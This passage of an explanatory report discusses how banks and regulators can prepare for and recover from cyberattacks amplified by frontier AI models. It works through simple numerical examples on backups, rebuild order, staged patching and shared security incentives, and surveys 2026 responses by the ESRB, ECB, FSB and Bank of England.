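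An attacker may wait until a bank's clean backups are gone. If the bank keeps backups for 30 days and discovers corruption that began 45 days ago, every backup contains bad data. Keeping some backups for a year preserves a clean one, but staff then have to re-enter 45 days of transactions. Comparing the backups with the records of counterparties and the central bank every week is a better remedy. If the comparison catches the corruption, the bank has to redo little more than a week's transactions.

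To recover from a cyberattack, a firm needs working computers as well as intact records. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports on an August 2026 letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors from Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Bailey stressed that firms must be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", which means starting with empty machines and reinstalling everything from clean copies.

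How soon essential services return depends more on the order in which a bank rebuilds its systems than on the total amount of work. A bank with 400 systems that rebuilds 8 a day needs 50 days to finish. If 24 of them are enough to pay wages and settle with other banks, rebuilding those first can restore these services in three days. Staff need to know in advance which 24 to rebuild, and they need a copy of the list that they can still read if the bank's computers are lost.

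Rebuilding systems is the best measure against an intruder who has hidden in many places, because it removes access that nobody has found. But it works only if staff also close the original opening, because otherwise the attacker can get back in the same way.

### Cash, hours and deadlines

Emergency lending limits the shortages that a frozen bank causes elsewhere, as the 1985 rescue of the Bank of New York and the discount window loans during the supplier attack showed.

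Central bank lending works about equally well against accidents and attacks, as long as the central bank can check the collateral and its own systems are running. An attacker could therefore target the collateral records. Banks can reduce that risk by pledging assets in advance, so that the central bank already has its own record of them.

Longer settlement hours help a bank that can still send payments, but only slowly. A team that enters 100 payments an hour can send 1,200 in a 12-hour day, or 1,500 if the day is extended by three hours. The measure costs little, and the Federal Reserve and the euro area's central banks have both used it successfully. However, a few extra hours can't make up for an outage that lasts days, and if the attacker has corrupted the payment instructions, they only give the bank more time to send incorrect payments.

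In a payment holiday, authorities or contracts give firms extra days to pay without defaulting, which prevents a temporary freeze from becoming a bankruptcy. The extension has to cover the whole chain. In the earlier example of three banks, if B gets three more days to pay C but C still has to pay its own creditors tonight, the shortage only moves to C. The extension may not bind foreign creditors.

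No country seems to have used a payment holiday against a cyber shock. The nearest precedent is March 1933, when the US government closed every bank to stop a run. Banks began to reopen after a week, once officials had judged them sound, and people brought back much of the cash they had withdrawn. After data corruption, officials would also need time to check the records before banks reopened. An adaptive attacker could time a second attack for the day the holiday ends. Announcing a holiday for only some banks could also start a run on the others.

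### Why capital does not restart a computer

Capital absorbs a bank's losses, but it isn't a reserve of cash or spare machines. Suppose two banks each have assets of 1,000, one with capital of 50 and the other with 100. Both lose their systems for ten days, and the outage costs each of them 20. Both remain solvent, with capital of 30 and 80, but their customers go without service for the same ten days.

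If fire sales afterwards cost each bank 40, the first becomes insolvent, but the second's extra capital keeps it solvent. Lenders who know this are also more willing to wait for the second bank during the outage.

### Speed against caution

Patching a flaw quickly can itself cause an outage at a bank. The ESRB's *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), a formal warning, describes how banks that receive too many critical patches at once must either test each one and stay exposed for longer, or test less and risk an outage. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the report behind the warning, adds that attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was. Current models can reportedly turn a patch into a working attack in much less than a day.

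The CrowdStrike failure is an example of the opposite danger, and it cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion, by estimates that the ESRB cites. Bailey also warned in the August letter of "resilience challenges" if firms' change, testing and recovery processes can't adapt, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

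Installing an update in stages is a compromise. Suppose 300 banks need the same patch and install it in ten groups of 30, an hour apart. If the patch is faulty and the fault shows within the hour, only 30 banks stop instead of 300. But the last group waits nine hours, and attackers may reach some banks before their turn. Counting a break-in and a failed update as equally harmful:

| Average time an unpatched bank lasts | Banks attackers reach during the rollout | Stages are better if more than this share of patches is faulty |
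|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 6 | 2% |
| 1 day | 50 | 18% |

If attackers are slow, even a small risk of a bad patch justifies installing it in stages. Banks facing fast attackers should usually install the patch everywhere at once, unless they have good reason to doubt it. Speed also matters because a break-in that corrupts records does far more harm than a crash that staff can fix the same day.

Banks face a similar choice when they find an intruder. The ESRB notes that waiting gives the attacker more time inside, while an immediate automatic response may interrupt services.

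Reconnecting too early can restart the spread. Suppose the authorities disconnect 100 banks, clean their systems and reconnect them all, but intruders remain at five. If the branching ratio is still 1.2, the attack has about an 85% chance of spreading widely again. If the banks have first repaired the flaw and replaced stolen logins, bringing the ratio down to 0.8, the five lead to only about 25 compromises in total.

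Getting the ratio below 1 is therefore more urgent than finding every intruder. Waiting to be certain that every intruder is gone also uses up the buffers of everyone who depends on those banks. A bank could first reconnect one newly built machine for its most important payments, with a limit on each payment, and keep everything else offline until the checks are finished.

### Two firms that share a risk

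Firms often spend less on these measures than the system needs, even when they understand the danger. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) explains why with a simple model. Its leading example is an airline that screens its own luggage but accepts transferred bags from an airline that doesn't.

Suppose firms A and B have connected systems, and a break-in would cost either of them 100. A firm without protection has a 20% chance of a direct break-in. If its partner has no protection, it also has a 10% chance of an intrusion through the partner, which its own protection can't stop. A firm suffers the loss at most once. A's expected cost, including what it pays for protection, is then:

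| | Protection costs 19 | Protection costs 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Both protect themselves | 19 | 22 |
| Only A does | 29 | 32 |
| Only B does | 20 | 20 |
| Neither does | 28 | 28 |

If protection costs 19, firm A should buy it if it expects firm B to do the same, but not otherwise. Both firms can remain unprotected at a cost of 28 each, even though both would prefer to pay 19. A regulator only has to make one firm buy protection, because the other then has a reason to buy it too.

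At a price of 22, A is better off without protection whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both go without it and each pays 28 instead of 22. In this case the regulator has to either require both to buy protection or subsidize it.

The model assumes a fixed chance of attack, but an adaptive attacker may turn to A once B has protected itself. If that raises A's chance of a direct break-in from 20% to 30%, A expects to lose 30, so it will pay 22 to prevent the loss. Firms can then spend a lot on protection, but partly to divert the attacker to other firms.

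The table also leaves out harm beyond the two firms, which in finance may be most of the harm. Adrian and colleagues cite the gap between private incentives and society's needs as a reason for public intervention. The problem is worse for small firms because, as the ESRB points out, some costs, such as software licences and specialist staff, are fixed. A firm half the size of A, with 50 to lose, would save at most 14 by spending the same 22. In its formal warning, the ESRB says that such a weakest link may affect the stability of the whole system.

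### The cost, and too few suppliers

Banks object that they can't do everything at once. In May 2026 their European trade body asked the ECB to relax some rules temporarily so that staff could work on urgent repairs, according to AFME's *Frontier AI* (2026). Adrian and colleagues accept that segmentation and strict access controls can be costly and difficult. Defence spending that keeps growing can also weaken a bank by taking money from its profits or core business.

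Whether a measure is worth its price depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose a bank can spend $50 million a year to shorten a severe outage by ten days, and each day would cost the bank $100 million and the whole economy $500 million. The spending is worthwhile for the bank if the chance of such an outage is at least 5% a year, and for the economy if it is at least 1%. Nobody can estimate that chance reliably, so the example shows only who should pay. If the chance is between 1% and 5%, the public has a reason to require or subsidise a measure the bank wouldn't buy for itself.

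Diversity has a harder limit because some products have only a few suppliers. The ESRB counts only one prominent developer of advanced AI models headquartered in the EU. Foreign governments can also cut off a supplier suddenly. According to the same ESRB report, which has data up to June 2026, Anthropic had withdrawn access to its latest models, citing US export controls. European banks that had planned their defences around those models would have needed a substitute.

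*Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026), an article for the ECB, also discusses uneven access. It argues that even banks with strong security are at risk when they lack the best models and depend on outside providers, according to a summary by EconoTimes, *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026).

Using more suppliers can increase average losses if the new ones are less secure. For example, one supplier might have a 0.5% yearly chance of failing, while ten smaller ones each have a 5% chance and serve a tenth of the clients. With the ten suppliers, a single failure stops only a tenth of the clients, but the average yearly loss is ten times higher. Two suppliers can also share a weakness, such as relying on the same cloud company.

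Banks that have no good alternative to their main supplier can still keep a simple service of their own for essential payments, store data in a format that another system can read, and insist that the supplier release updates in stages. These measures do not replace the supplier, but they lengthen the time a bank can manage without it.

### What authorities did in 2026

In a joint statement in May, Britain's Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority told firms to prepare for large numbers of fixes to third-party software, including open-source software, and encouraged them to consider automated defences, according to FinTech Global's *UK regulators warn firms on AI-driven cyber risks* (2026).

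The ESRB took the most formal step, adopting a warning on 25 June and publishing it on 7 July. It had just raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe", according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). In the warning, the ESRB acknowledges that there is no fully effective way to limit the risk if attacks hit many institutions at once. It calls for banks, software makers, AI developers, open-source maintainers and authorities to act together, but sets no deadlines or recovery times.

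The Bank of England gave a similar warning on the same day in its half-yearly stability report. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, says the report also confirms an upcoming consultation on how firms manage these risks.

The ECB asked for the most specific action. Its letter, also dated 7 July, went to the 110 banks it supervises directly, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). Each bank had to submit a plan by 31 October setting out resources, responsibilities and deadlines. Buch asked for faster patching, better detection and checks on suppliers in the short term, and for segmentation, newer systems and tested recovery in the longer term. The ECB also postponed its yearly technology questionnaire by five months to free up staff, which met part of the banks' request for relief.

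Euro-area banks' plans for frontier AI cyber risks may be badly needed. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three quarters of them poor scores. The ECB was still reviewing the plans in early December, according to *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026), so it is too early to say whether they have changed anything.

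PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reports that Bailey, in his August letter, was also concerned that many countries lack effective procedures for the release of advanced models. He wants developers to have adequate testing and security in place before release, and financial firms to prepare for several firms failing at once. The FSB can't impose any of this on AI companies, but it says it is looking at what it can do within its mandate (FSB, 2026).

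The Bank for International Settlements published Yong's paper on machine-driven attacks. It also published a bulletin on how AI changes the incentives and abilities of attackers and defenders, and on possible policy responses.

Some experts think the response is too slow. On 3 December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. Banks can't fix the patching problem alone, because they can't install a patch that their supplier hasn't written.

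These documents give government systems much less attention than financial ones. The ECB's letter is for banks only. The ESRB's warning covers public and private operators of payment and settlement systems, and its report includes a scenario in which spies infiltrate central banks and supervisors, but neither deals with tax offices, benefit payments or land registers. The Bank of England and the BIS also concentrate on finance. The safer AI releases Bailey calls for would also protect public services, but his advice on recovery is for financial firms. Adrian and colleagues come closest to covering both sectors, with a "whole-of-nation approach" that brings government and private firms together, but they set no target for how soon pension payments must resume.
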